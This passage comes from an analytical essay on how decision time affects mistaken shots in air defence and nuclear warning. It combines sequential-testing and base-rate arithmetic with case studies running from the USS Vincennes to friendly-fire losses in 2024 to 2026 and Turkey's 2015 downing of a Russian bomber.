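The thresholds depend on how many errors the commander will accept. For an error rate r in each direction, they lie at about plus and minus ln((1 − r)/r). With 1% errors that is 4.6, meaning that the evidence must favour one answer by 99 to 1. With 10% errors it is 2.2, or 9 to 1. The expected number of looks is then approximately

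(1 − 2r) × ln((1 − r)/r) ÷ average evidence per look.

Suppose each look adds 0.125 log-likelihood units on average. This is weak evidence, about what a speed reading would provide if the average speeds of hostile and friendly aircraft differed by half a standard deviation. At two seconds a look, the test takes the following times.

| Errors each way | Evidence per look | Average looks | Average time |
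|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.125 | 36 | 72 seconds |
| 10% | 0.125 | 14 | 28 seconds |
| 1% | 0.25 | 18 | 36 seconds |
| 10% | 0.25 | 7 | 14 seconds |

Wald and Wolfowitz proved that no other test with the same error rates needs fewer looks on average. A computer therefore can't beat these times with a better rule for when to stop. It has to take looks faster or get more evidence from each one, for example by recognising a pattern in the radar return that a human would miss.

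If software doubles the evidence per look, both times halve. Against the slow missile, the 1% test now takes 36 of the 100 seconds instead of 72. A commander could keep the 1% standard and give an officer the other 36 seconds to review the track or call the sector headquarters. The software could instead keep collecting evidence for the full 72 seconds, which would cut errors to about 1 in 8,000. The unit could also fire after 36 seconds, or accept 10% errors and fire after 14. All of these options use the same software, so an opponent who knew how good it was still would not know whether it made the crew more careful or more dangerous.

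The fast missile leaves less choice because the original sensors need more than 25 seconds on average to meet even the 10% standard, and the improved ones need more than that to meet the 1% standard. The evidence per look would have to nearly triple for the 1% test to fit in that time, and even then there would be no time for a telephone call.

Wald's test has no deadline, and adding one changes the best rule. Frazier and Yu (2007), in *Sequential Hypothesis Testing Under Stochastic Deadlines*, show that for many kinds of deadline the evidence threshold should fall as time runs out. *Opportunistic Detection Rules* (2016) finds that at the last observation the threshold depends only on how likely each possibility was to begin with and how harmful each error would be. An operator who fires on weaker evidence in the final seconds may therefore be following the best available rule.

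*Stochastic Choice and Optimal Sequential Sampling* (Fudenberg, Strack and Strzalecki, 2015) shows that when people choose for themselves when to stop, their fast choices are more likely to be right than their slow ones, provided their initial beliefs were correct. They stop early because the evidence is clear. A crew that identifies an airliner in five seconds may have had an easy case, which is different from having only five seconds for a hard one.

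### Errors that repeat

The test's error rates hold only if the errors in successive readings are independent. Radar readings taken two seconds apart often share the same distortion. If half the error in each reading carries over into the next, three readings provide about as much information as one independent reading, and the 1% test needs about 216 seconds instead of 72. Software that ignores this correlation will stop the test much too early while still displaying a 1% error rate.

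A fault that affects every look does even more damage. Suppose 2% of friendly aircraft have a dead transponder, or a track number that the crew has confused with another, as happened aboard the Vincennes. If the fault makes every look point towards hostile, the 1% test misidentifies about 3% of friendly aircraft. The more exact test, with a nominal error rate of 1 in 8,000, still misidentifies 2%. Beyond that point, extra seconds with the same sensor make the crew more confident but not more accurate. Thirty seconds spent asking civilian controllers about the flight could be worth more than another hour of radar data. Human review adds as little as the extra radar data if automation bias leads the reviewer to accept the system's classification.

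Nuclear warning shows how much this assumption matters. Marsh (1985), in *The Probability of Accidental Nuclear War*, calculated how often American infrared satellites and ground radars would give overlapping false alarms of a missile attack. Assuming one false alarm a year and independent errors, Marsh got an expected wait of at least 19,467 years. But if one alarm in a hundred came from a fault that affected data from both the satellites and the radars, overlapping alarms would occur about once a century.

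Such a fault could arise in the computers that process the data. Marsh reports that during the false alarms of 1978 to 1980 at NORAD, the American and Canadian air-defence command, the sensor sites' own displays showed no sign of a launch. Calling a site could expose the error because the call bypassed the faulty equipment.

### How often a "hostile" verdict is right

A test with a 1% error rate can still be wrong about most of the aircraft it labels hostile. Suppose that in peacetime 1 in 200 tracked aircraft is hostile. Of 20,000 aircraft, 100 are hostile, and the test flags 99 of them. It also flags 199 of the 19,900 friendly or neutral aircraft, or 1%. Only 99 of the 298 flagged aircraft, or 33%, are hostile. With a 10% error rate, the test flags 90 hostile aircraft and 1,990 others, so about 4% of the flagged aircraft are hostile.

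In open war, where perhaps half the tracks are hostile, the same tests are right 99% and 90% of the time when they label a track hostile. A crew with a good wartime record could therefore be dangerous with the same sensors and software in the first hours of a crisis, when most of the aircraft on its screen are still airliners.

Marsh's figures from NORAD show how low a real base rate can be. From 1977 to 1983 its officers held 999 conferences to evaluate possible missile threats. Six led to the next stage, a threat assessment conference. Many of the 999 were reasonable responses to something real, such as a Soviet test launch, but none involved an attack.

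A commander can allow for a low base rate by demanding more evidence. If 1 track in 200 is hostile, a hostile track needs about 78 looks, or 156 seconds, for 99% of "hostile" verdicts to be right and only 1% of attackers to be missed. That is longer than the window against even the slow missile. Doubling the evidence per look cuts the time to 78 seconds, which fits within that window. The strongest argument for AI in air defence is that it could let a crew apply a peacetime standard of proof that it otherwise has no time for.

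However, the standard of evidence people apply depends on their estimate of the base rate, and in a crisis they may raise that estimate too soon. *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) quotes Blair's account that NORAD in effect gave equal weight to satellites, radars and strategic intelligence, and that positive signs from any two were enough for high confidence that an attack was under way. In a tense week, intelligence might supply the first sign and a faulty sensor the second. An air-defence crew that assumes half its tracks are hostile, when the true figure is still 1 in 200, would likewise trust a verdict that is wrong two times out of three.

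The base-rate calculation leaves out information about the particular track. An aircraft that took off from an enemy bomber base is more likely to be hostile than one on a published air route, though an attacker could use that route as cover. The calculation also leaves out the consequences of errors. Weiner and Rocklin's *Discrimination Performance Requirements for Ballistic Missile Defense* studies a defence that must tell warheads from decoys, where false alarms waste interceptors and misses let warheads through. A defender with plenty of interceptors can tolerate many false alarms, but the same false-alarm rate would be unacceptable with airliners in the sky.

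### Alarms that outlast the window

Wallace, Crissey and Sennott (1986), in *Accidental Nuclear War*, modelled nuclear warning as a race between the time needed to resolve a false alarm and the time left to respond. As Barrett and colleagues restate the model, resolution times are exponentially distributed, and the chance that an alarm is still unresolved when the window closes is

exp(−w/y),

where w is the length of the window and y is the average time needed to resolve an alarm. If y is 3 minutes, 3.6% of alarms outlast a 10-minute window and 19% outlast a 5-minute one. Halving the window makes the dangerous outcome about five times as likely.

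Whether this matters in a given crisis depends on how many alarms occur. NORAD held between 43 and 255 possible-threat conferences a year. Wallace, in an interview with Banner (1986) in *Untrustworthy PALS*, based the length of a crisis on the Cuban crisis of 1962, when the worst danger lasted 13 days and the heightened alert lasted 30. Combining these figures with the 3-minute average gives the chance that at least one alarm will outlast the window.

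| Crisis | 10-minute window | 5-minute window |
|---|---|---|
| 13 days, at 43 alarms a year | 5% | 25% |
| 30 days, at 255 alarms a year | 53% | 98% |

Wallace and colleagues concluded that a false alarm severe enough to trigger an attack would occur in about 50% of lengthy crises if the superpowers adopted launch on warning. Marsh had already objected to work by Sennott and Crissey that counted every possible-threat conference as a false alarm. Counting only the alarms that reached a threat assessment gives about one a year, and an 8% chance of at least one in a 30-day crisis. Marsh's definition is closer to what would alarm a president in peacetime. But Barrett and colleagues accept that officers might treat an unresolved lower-level alarm much more seriously in a crisis, so neither count is clearly right.

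Barrett and colleagues also acknowledge that the exponential distribution rests more on mathematical reasoning than on data. It implies that an alarm that has already lasted nine minutes is as likely to end in the next minute as one that has just begun, but alarms that are easy to resolve probably end sooner. Suppose 90% of alarms last 2 minutes on average and the other 10% last 12, which keeps the overall average at 3. Then 14% outlast a 5-minute window and 5% outlast a 10-minute one, so the extra five minutes cut the danger by a factor of less than three, instead of five.

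After an unresolved alarm, a leader would still have to decide whether to launch. Barrett and colleagues had no historical case from which to estimate how likely a leader would be to launch during a crisis, so they allowed any probability from 0 to 1. Their median estimate of the yearly risk of inadvertent war between the United States and Russia was 0.9%, with a 90% range from 0.02% to 7%. That range is too wide to tell whether the danger is remote or pressing.

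Their comparison of policies is more useful. If both countries kept their missile submarines far from each other's coasts, and each believed the other had done so, the median would fall to 0.3%. The model leaves the number of alarms and the time needed to resolve them unchanged, so the whole benefit comes from longer windows.

A government can also gain time by requiring less evidence. Barrett and colleagues estimate that American leaders facing an apparent attack by land-based missiles would most likely have about 15 minutes to decide if they waited for both satellites and radars to confirm it, and about 20 if they accepted confirmation from just one of the two. The extra five minutes are clearly a gain only if officers use them to look for the missing confirmation.

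Wallace told Banner that a person with one minute does no better than a computer, and that even ten minutes would make little difference to human decisions. His model nevertheless gives ten minutes much more value than five. The two views are compatible because technicians can use the extra time to find a broken circuit, even if it is too short for a president to decide whether to go to war.

An air campaign could produce alarms that no technician can resolve. Barrett and colleagues report that in a crisis, American officers would have treated the loss of a warning sensor to presumed hostile action as a positive sign of nuclear attack. More time to decide helps if the sensor has failed, but not if an aircraft has bombed it.

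### The first-strike threshold

A government that fears attack faces the operator's last look on a larger scale. Let p be the probability that its rival is about to attack. If it strikes first and no attack was coming, it bears the cost C of a needless war. If it waits and the attack comes, it suffers D, the additional loss from being hit first instead of hitting first. Striking has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C, and waiting has an expected cost of p × D. Striking is the cheaper choice when

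p > C/(C + D).

Ellsberg (1960), in *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices*, called this threshold the "critical risk". If C is 100 and D is 25, a government should strike only if it thinks an attack is more than 80% likely. The threshold falls to 50% if D is 100 and to 20% if D is 400.

Suppose two rivals both start at 80%, and each thinks there is a 30% chance that the other will attack. Both wait at first. Each then moves its fighters to open airfields near the border and buys missiles fast enough to destroy the other's fighters on the ground. D rises to 400 for both. Each still estimates a 30% chance of attack, but that is now above both thresholds. Each government can also work out that the other's threshold has fallen, which is a good reason to raise its own estimate of the chance of attack.

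One side can lower both thresholds by itself. Ellsberg gives the example of the United States placing unprotected, slow-reacting missiles in Europe. The missiles would do great damage if the United States struck first, but the Soviet Union could easily destroy them if it struck first. Soviet leaders would therefore have more to lose by waiting, and American leaders would have more to gain by attacking.

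Passive defence lowers D and so raises the threshold. If striking first saves a government nothing, D is zero and the threshold is 100%.

The formula treats p as given, although each side's fear depends on the other's. *Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (Schelling, 1980) tries to calculate the effect of this dependence. In its example, peace is worth 1 to each side, a successful surprise attack 0.5, simultaneous attack 0 and being surprised −0.5, which puts the threshold at 50%. If each side knows that the other has a 20% chance of attacking irrationally, both still prefer to wait, and their fears of each other's fears add nothing. If the chance is 80%, both attack. Between fully rational players, fear therefore has no effect until it crosses the threshold, at which point war becomes certain.

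Schelling could produce a gradual spiral only by changing the model. In one version the players become nervous. In another they are rational but rely on imperfect warning systems, which can mistake a seagull for an aircraft or an aircraft for a seagull. A government that fears a surprise attack requires less evidence before it responds, so it becomes more likely to attack because of a false alarm. Its rival then has more to fear and will usually require less evidence too. Both end up with more sensitive alerts than they would have chosen together.

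Better warning technology should help, since it allows fewer errors of both kinds, and Schelling suggests that the richer side might even pay to improve its rival's system. But he adds that some improvements could lead both sides to choose settings that produce more false alarms. Better software gives the air-defence crew the same choice, with the added problem that neither government can see which setting the other has chosen.

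The first-strike model allows governments only to strike or wait, but real governments can also disperse their aircraft, raise the alert, telephone the rival or give way. Nobody can measure C or D, and leaders may act on impulse or lose control of subordinates, as Ellsberg recognised. He described his framework as "in no sense a machine for providing answers". The rarity of preemptive wars suggests that governments usually set C very high or p very low. Knowing which would be useful, because a faster weapon has little effect on C, the cost of a needless war, but can quickly change a frightened government's estimate of p.

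## Mistaken shots and attacks answered too late

A commander who asks for less evidence before firing will stop more attackers but also hit more innocent aircraft. The US Navy made a similar tradeoff in the Persian Gulf after one of its frigates failed to stop an attack in 1987. It told its captains to defend themselves earlier, and the following summer a cruiser shot down an airliner.

### The Stark and the Vincennes

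On 17 May 1987 an Iraqi jet fired two anti-ship missiles at the frigate USS Stark and killed 37 sailors. Iraq and Iran were at war, and both were attacking merchant ships in the Gulf. The Stark's crew knew about the jet well before it attacked, first from an American surveillance aircraft and then from their own radar. They expected it to look for a tanker, as Iraqi jets usually did. They radioed challenges only in the last minutes and never fired in defence. The captain already had the authority to shoot, and the Navy's investigators concluded that the rules of engagement had been adequate. Iraq apologised and called the attack a mistake. The US government, which saw Iran as the greater danger in the Gulf, accepted the apology.

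The Navy nevertheless revised the rules. Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, described the change in his endorsement of the *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (Fogarty, 1988). Commanders learned that they did not have to wait to be shot at and that they had an "unambiguous responsibility" to protect their ships. A notice warned pilots that they could be at risk if they ignored a ship's challenge, but few airlines changed their routes. The new rules made captains more willing to fire but did not help crews tell an airliner from a fighter.

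On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that airliners shared with the Iranian military. The Vincennes shot it down seven minutes later. Captain Will Rogers had less than five minutes between learning of a possible threat and having to decide whether to fire. The aircraft was closing at five or six miles a minute, and Rogers wanted to fire before it came much nearer than ten miles.

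His crew had reasons to expect an attack. Intelligence officers had warned of something unusual over the Fourth of July weekend. Iran had recently moved F-14 fighters to Bandar Abbas, and in April it had launched jets from there in support of an attack on American ships. The airliner had also taken off 27 minutes behind schedule. It was inside its 20-mile-wide air corridor but three or four miles from the centre, which was unusual for an airliner.

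Rogers could fire on his own authority, but some of what his crew told him was wrong. The ship's Aegis system, which connects its radar, displays and missiles, recorded the flight accurately. Crowe points out that nobody had advertised it as able to identify types of aircraft. The crew identified the plane as an F-14 from a transponder code associated with Iranian F-14s, which the airliner was not sending. The operator had pointed his equipment at the area around Bandar Abbas, and it did not follow the airliner automatically, so he may have picked up another aircraft. One officer suggested that the track might be a commercial flight, but nobody else in the command centre questioned the F-14 label.

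Crowe found the misreading of altitude the most puzzling error. Rogers received correct altitudes until the aircraft was about 15 nautical miles away. Then a sailor reported that it was descending, as an attacker might. It was actually climbing and was above 13,000 feet when the ship fired. Three other members of the watch team also believed it was descending, though perhaps not independently. Fogarty found that only 20 to 30 seconds passed between the first report of a descent and the decision to fire.

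Crowe did not think any of these errors decided the outcome. He argued that without the F-14 label, the track would have remained "unidentified assumed hostile" and Rogers would have had to treat it the same way. Crowe meant this as a defence of the captain, but it is a serious criticism of the procedure, because Rogers was waiting for proof that the aircraft was harmless, which an airliner whose pilots do not answer the radio cannot supply. More time with the same sensors might have exposed the altitude error but still left the aircraft under suspicion.

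A second American warship, USS Sides, was also tracking the airliner. According to the Iran Chamber Society's *Shooting Down Iran Air Flight 655*, its crew judged the aircraft non-hostile and turned to other matters seconds before the Vincennes fired. They had about as much time as the Vincennes's crew but more attention to spare, because the Sides was not in the gunfight.

Crowe listed seven problems that Rogers could neither control nor discount: the short decision window, the surface battle, the aircraft's origin, its course, its silence on the radio, the lack of any telling radar emissions, and the natural suspicion that it had come to help the gunboats. The window was short partly because of earlier choices. A long-range radar normally gives a crew extra time, but Crowe conceded that this advantage largely disappears close to an enemy airfield. Commanders could have weighed that hours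 earlier, before the ship went after the gunboats, or months earlier, when the Navy decided to send an Aegis cruiser into the strait.

Crowe was not a neutral judge, because he had given the first public account of the shootdown. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* compared that account with Fogarty's findings. Crowe had said that the aircraft was diving, outside its usual corridor and flying at more than 500 miles an hour, but Fogarty found that it was climbing, inside the corridor and flying at no more than 475. A government whose airliner had been shot down would have had good reason to take Crowe's account for a cover story.

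The Pentagon cleared Rogers and withdrew the one censure a lower headquarters had issued. The United States compensated the victims' families in 1996 but did not fully acknowledge responsibility, according to EBSCO's *USS Vincennes Shoots Down Iranian Civilian Plane*. Iran's leaders called the shootdown deliberate, yet two weeks later they accepted a ceasefire in the war with Iraq. If they really believed the United States was entering that war against them, the belief may have pushed them towards peace.

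### Patriot batteries in Iraq, 2003

*Why modern militaries still shoot down their own aircraft* (Abraham, 2026) describes how American Patriot air defences shot down a British military aircraft and a US Navy fighter in separate incidents during the invasion of Iraq. The Patriot can identify targets and can also carry out engagements by itself.

The first aircraft was a Royal Air Force Tornado returning to Kuwait on 23 March 2003. The battery's software classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The battery's crew interrogated it for a friendly code and got no answer, probably because the Tornado's transponder had failed. They believed a missile was heading for them, so they fired in self-defence and killed both airmen.

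The British board of inquiry found that the crew had about one minute to decide. It also found several earlier faults. The criteria for classifying a track as an anti-radiation missile were too broad for the threat from Iraq. The battery had not loaded one set of identification codes. Its communications equipment had not arrived, so the crew could not easily see the wider air picture. They had trained to recognise generic threats and had little practice at spotting false alarms. The board also supported the case for delay more directly than most official findings do. It thought that if the crew had held fire, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

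Within days, an American F-16 pilot detected a Patriot radar locking on to his aircraft, mistook it for an enemy radar and fired at it. Nobody was hurt. On 2 April, a Patriot unit mistook a Navy F/A-18 for a ballistic missile and shot it down, killing the pilot.

In 2005 the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, reviewed the system's performance. It found that the equipment for identifying friendly aircraft had performed poorly and that batteries did not share a good enough picture of the airspace. It also criticised the Army for operating the system largely automatically, with crews who had learned to trust the software. That arrangement suited a heavy missile attack, but in this war Iraq fired few missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. The board put the ratio of friendly to enemy objects at about 4,000 to 1, which makes the base-rate problem worse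 than in the case of 1 hostile aircraft in 200. With so many Patriot units watching so many friendly aircraft, even a very rare error was likely to kill someone.

John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, had worked on the Patriot early in its development and returned to it after the shootdowns. He concluded that designers had automated one task after another without working out what was left for the operators to do. The operators ended up supervising a machine that was usually right, which is tedious and hard to do well. Army training made this worse by drilling crews in fixed routines, when they needed enough expertise to recognise cases the software would get wrong. Hawley also wrote that testers had seen the Patriot misclassify aircraft before the war, and that nobody had acted on it firmly enough.

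Hawley's account explains why a human with the final say may add little protection. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had a minute and checked for a friendly code, but they had no second source of information, and their training gave them little reason to doubt the first. The Patriot software followed criteria that engineers had written. Nothing in the findings implicates machine learning, and the same is true of Aegis in 1988.

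### Flight 752

Early on 8 January 2020 Iran fired ballistic missiles at bases in Iraq that housed American troops, in retaliation for the American killing of General Qassem Soleimani. Its air defences then waited for a counterattack. Iran did not close its airspace, and airliners kept leaving Tehran. A few hours later a short-range missile unit of the Revolutionary Guards fired two missiles at Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752, minutes after take-off, and killed all 176 people on board.

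Iran's civil aviation investigators traced the error to the unit's failure to realign the launcher with north after moving it, which left its bearings wrong by 107 degrees. An aircraft climbing away from the airport therefore appeared to be approaching the city, and the operator took it for a cruise missile. He needed approval from a command centre to fire. He tried to report the target, could not get through, and fired without it.

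The head of the Guards' aerospace force said that the operator had ten seconds to decide. According to the investigators' chronology, he had longer, though still less than a minute. He was short of time, but with extra seconds he would have seen the same false bearing on his display. A working link to the command centre might have saved the aircraft. Following the rule that he needed approval to fire might also have saved it, because he had received no reply and so should not have fired. Closing the airspace would have protected the passengers whatever he did, and senior officials had hours to do it. Canadian investigators found no evidence that anyone had planned the attack, and they put much of the blame on the failure to close the airspace.

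Iran denied responsibility for three days before admitting it. Protests followed in the country. Canada, Sweden, Ukraine and the United Kingdom later took Iran to the International Court of Justice, but none of them threatened force. Iran and the United States had already signalled that they did not want another round of strikes.

### Tower 22

On 28 January 2024, a drone from an Iran-backed militia hit the living quarters at Tower 22, a small American base in Jordan, killing three soldiers and injuring more than 40. American officials at first suggested that the base had failed to stop the drone because it was confused with an American one due back at about the same time. They later offered another explanation, that the drone had flown too low for the base to detect. If the first account is right, the crew had a track but too readily assumed it was friendly, whereas under the second they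 had no track to deliberate about.

Militias had attacked American forces in the region more than 150 times in the preceding months, and Washington had kept its responses limited. After the deaths, President Biden waited five days and then ordered strikes on more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria, but none in Iran. This was a much larger military response than any of the mistaken shots provoked. The cases are not equivalent, because the militia meant to kill, but stopping the drone would have removed the reason for the strikes. People who argue for slower decisions therefore have to account for the escalation that can follow when a defender fails to stop a real attack.

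### American jets lost to their own side

The US Navy shot down one of its own fighters over the Red Sea on 21 December 2024, during operations against the Houthi movement in Yemen. *Five minutes of chaos* (Seck, 2025) describes the official investigation. Within about a minute, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired two missiles at F/A-18s belonging to the carrier it was escorting. One missile hit a jet, whose two aviators survived, and the other narrowly missed a second jet. The Navy has a code word, "Bittersweet", to warn of possible friendly fire, but commanders saw the danger too late to use it.

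The investigators called the incident entirely avoidable. They blamed rushed training, failed equipment and long-standing habits of miscommunication. Abraham adds that the ships had trained too little together and that internal checks were weak. The last few minutes were hurried, but people had had a long time to correct the faults that led to the incident.

Less is known about the three American F-15Es that went down over Kuwait at about 7 a.m. on 2 March 2026, the third day of the American and Israeli war against Iran. All six crew members ejected and survived. US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, said in *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (CENTCOM, 2026) that Kuwaiti air defences had shot them down by mistake during attacks by Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones. Kuwait acknowledged the incident. Neither country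 named the unit that had fired, as Jennings (2026) pointed out in *US F-15Es shot down by Kuwaiti 'friendly fire', crews eject*.

Within two days, attention had moved from missile batteries to a Kuwaiti fighter. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* cited people familiar with the episode who suspected at least one F/A-18. TWZ's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Hornet Responsible For Shooting Down Three USAF F-15E Strike Eagles* (2026) relayed a Wall Street Journal reporter's more specific account, which TWZ could not confirm, that a single Hornet fired three missiles while Iranian drones were entering Kuwaiti airspace. Later articles treat the Hornet's role as settled, including Naylor's *F-15E pilot downed over Iran had been shot down a month prior* (2026) and the Air Force Times' *Congressional report tallies 42 US aircraft lost or damaged* (2026).

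Neither government appears to have published the outcome of an investigation. In late September, the Brazilian report *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* (Valduga, 2026) described the inquiry as still open and the misidentification as not fully explained. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026), updated in October, lists the three jets as losses to friendly fire and does not name a shooter. The Hornet most likely shot them down, but that account still comes from unnamed sources.

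If that account is right, lack of time is a poor explanation for the shots. A former fighter pilot told Air & Space Forces Magazine that a pilot on air defence first interrogates the other aircraft's transponder and, if there is no friendly reply, goes to look at the aircraft. A missing reply alone does not justify a shot. The former pilot inferred from the crews' survival that the missiles had come from behind and were probably heat-seeking, which suggests a fairly close engagement. Expectation may have mattered more, because an Iranian drone had killed six American soldiers in Kuwait the day before and Kuwaiti forces were on edge. Someone who had mistaken one jet for an Iranian aircraft could also easily have misidentified the jets flying with it, an error that American doctrine calls "guilt by association" and warns against.

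A more recent loss shows another way friendly fire could widen a war. On 4 December 2026 an American F-16 went down near the Strait of Hormuz, and the pilot was soon safe. That day President Trump said that the aircraft might have had a technical problem or "maybe it was hit". *Friendly Fire Believed Responsible for Downed F-16 Near Iran* (Gordon, 2026) reports that Iran's military denied responsibility and suggested American friendly fire. *Downing of U.S. F-16 fighter jet near Strait of Hormuz* (CBS News, 2026) reports that Central Command's preliminary investigation also attributed the loss to friendly fire, citing "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft".

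American forces had already struck Iranian air defences several times that year after their aircraft were targeted. If they had blamed Iran again, they could have retaliated for an American mistake. They had time to investigate because the pilot was alive and nobody expected a second shot. The case is weak evidence of how a government would behave if it had lost several aircraft in an hour and expected more attacks.

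### How much was lack of time

To judge whether speed was to blame in these cases, it is more useful to ask what another minute or two would have changed, with everything else the same, than whether the crew was in a hurry, because almost every crew was. The answers below are judgements, and some are close calls.

| Case | Main problems besides time | Would a little more time have helped? |
|---|---|---|
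| Stark, 1987 | Expectation; a watch team slow to react | Probably not, since the crew did not use the time it had |
| Vincennes, 1988 | Wrong code, misread altitude, expected attack | Perhaps, if someone had checked the altitude |
| Tornado, 2003 | Broad criteria, missing codes, poor links, weak training | Probably, because the track would have changed |
| Flight 752, 2020 | Misaligned launcher, failed link, expected attack | Only if the operator had reached his superiors |
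| Tower 22, 2024 | Late detection or confusion with a friendly drone | Yes, if detection was late |
| Gettysburg, 2024 | Training, equipment, miscommunication | Probably, if the carrier had got a warning through |
| Kuwait, 2026 | Not established | Unknown |

Where more time would have helped, it would have allowed new information to arrive, such as a changed flight path or a call from someone who knew better. This is what the arithmetic of repeated errors would predict. The Stark is the exception to any simple rule about haste, because its crew had information and time but still did too little, thinking they knew what the Iraqi pilot was going to do.

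An earlier case comes close to testing deliberation without a short deadline. In April 1994, two American F-15 pilots shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing 26 people. The helicopters were slow and posed no threat to the jets. The pilots first flew past to look at them, a procedure meant to catch mistakes, but still mistook them for Iraqi helicopters. Some of the crew of the American surveillance aircraft controlling the area had known the helicopters were there. Abraham notes that a congressional review found a chain of failures in command, communication, coordination and identification.

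The most common factor in these incidents is what the crews expected. The Stark's crew expected a harmless jet, those who fired on Flight 655 and Flight 752 expected an attack, and the Patriot crews had trained for missiles. This matters for escalation because a crisis raises every crew's expectation of attack at the same time. Lack of time contributes indirectly, by leaving the expectation unchallenged. A commander who wants fewer mistaken shots might therefore gain more from a reliable line to civilian controllers, or from an officer whose only task is to argue that the track is friendly, than from ten extra seconds to decide.

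The cases support the view that having little time to decide makes some identification errors harder to catch, but they offer little evidence that a mistaken shot leads to a larger war.

### Why the mistakes did not widen a war

In several cases the two sides were allies. Britain was not going to attack the United States for shooting down a Tornado, and Central Command thanked Kuwait for its help in the same statement that announced the loss of three jets. Friendly-fire incidents are therefore good evidence of how crews make mistakes, but they provide almost no evidence about retaliation unless the victim wrongly blames its enemy for the loss, as could have happened with the F-16.

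Prompt admission probably helped in Kuwait, where survivors, wreckage and video would have made denial difficult anyway. Iraq's quick apology for attacking the Stark also made it easier for Washington to drop the matter. But admission does not seem to have been necessary to avoid a military reprisal. Iran denied for three days that it had shot down Flight 752, and the United States gave a false account of Flight 655, yet neither shootdown led to one.

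The victims' weakness better explains those two cases. By July 1988 Iran was exhausted by eight years of war, and American forces had badly damaged its navy in April. Ukraine and Canada had no realistic military option against Iran in 2020, and no wish for one. The Stark case suggests political interest instead, because the United States could easily have punished Iraq but chose not to at a time when it wanted Iraq to hold out against Iran.

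Two strong rivals in a crisis could not rely on any of these conditions. They would not be allies, each could retaliate, and each might doubt the other's apology. The Vincennes case comes closest, and the Iranian government did misread the shot as deliberate. So the first three steps of the argument about a hurried shot more or less happened. The fourth, retaliation, did not, perhaps because Iran was weak.

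### The engagements nobody investigated

Investigators study engagements that ended badly, so a crew that waits, identifies an airliner and lets it pass is rarely the subject of a report. On 2 July 1988, during a tense week in the Gulf, USS Halsey warned away a potentially threatening Iranian F-14 and did not need to fire. Crowe's endorsement mentions the encounter only because USS Vincennes, operating under the same revised rules, shot down Iran Air Flight 655 the next day. Nobody knows how many similar encounters there were, so nobody can say whether the new rules led to one mistaken shot in a hundred challenges or one in several thousand.

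Near misses are also absent from the public record unless they happen alongside a disaster. The near miss of the second jet over the Red Sea is on record largely because the first jet crashed. If both missiles had missed, the Navy would probably have investigated, but it might not have published 152 pages about it.

How common friendly fire appears also depends on the denominator. By October 2026 the Congressional Research Service had counted four F-15Es destroyed in the war with Iran, three of them by friendly fire. Those three were less than 4% of the 81 American aircraft of all kinds that it counted as lost or damaged. Estimating the chance that a crew will shoot at a friendly aircraft would require a different denominator, the number of times a crew had another aircraft in its sights, and American and allied fighters had flown some 2,000 strikes by the fourth day alone.

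The published record also covers American forces far more than others. They investigate themselves and release at least part of the results. Kuwait has released very little, and Iran's findings about Flight 752 came from the state whose unit had fired. Other militaries may have fired mistaken shots that outsiders still believe were deliberate, and governments may have passed off deliberate shots as mistakes. A larger collection of accidents would not show how often speed leads to escalation unless it also included crises in which crews had little time and nothing went wrong.

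## Air incidents and campaigns involving nuclear-armed states

In the past decade or so, Turkey has shot down a Russian bomber, India and Pakistan have bombed each other's air bases, and Ukrainian drones have hit radars and bombers that belong to Russia's nuclear forces. Most of these acts were deliberate, so the governments attacked could not blame them on a nervous crew. None led to the use of a nuclear weapon, but the cases differ in how long people had to decide and how close the attacks came to nuclear forces. Those differences are more useful than the shared outcome for judging the effects of speed.

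### The Russian bomber on the Turkish border

On 24 November 2015, two Russian Su-24 bombers operating in Syria crossed a narrow strip of Turkish territory, and a Turkish F-16 shot one of them down. No NATO member had destroyed a Russian or Soviet warplane since the Korean War. Both airmen ejected, but Syrian rebels shot and killed the pilot as he parachuted down, and a Russian marine died during the rescue of the other airman.

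According to the Turkish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Downing of the Aircraft Which Has Violated the Turkish Airspace* (2015), radar operators warned the two Russian aircraft ten times in five minutes to turn south. Turkey told the UN Security Council that the incursion itself lasted only 17 seconds and reached 1.36 miles into the country, as reported in Hürriyet Daily News' *Two Russian warplanes violated Turkish airspace for 17 seconds*. Russia denied that its aircraft had crossed the border or received any warning. The crew may not have heard the warnings, because Turkey broadcast them on an international emergency frequency that the Su-24's standard radio could not pick up without extra equipment.

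Seventeen seconds left no time to consult anyone. Later analysis put the F-16 between 14 and 19 km from its target, and a missile averaging 1 km a second would take 14 to 19 seconds to reach it. If those figures are right, the pilot fired at about the time the bomber crossed the border.

Turkey shot down a Russian jet in 2015 under a rule it had adopted three years earlier. After Syria shot down a Turkish jet in 2012, Prime Minister Recep Tayyip Erdoğan complained that a brief incursion was no reason to attack, yet Turkey began to treat every military aircraft approaching from Syria as a threat. Doğru and Güçlüten (2022), in *An Assessment of the Russian Jet Downed by Turkey*, infer from official statements that Ankara also let lower levels of command apply this rule. Turkish forces then shot down a Syrian helicopter, a Syrian fighter and an unidentified drone. When Russian aircraft strayed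 over the border in October 2015, Turkish officials told the Russian ambassador that pilots had standing orders to fire on intruders of any nationality.

The shootdown shows the weakness of deliberating in advance, because Ankara wrote the rule with Syria in mind and then applied it to a nuclear power. Turkey says it learned the bomber's nationality only from Russian announcements afterwards. If so, the pilot fired without knowing the most important political fact about the target. Doğru and Güçlüten conclude that Turkey acted within the law but hastily, and failed to foresee the consequences.

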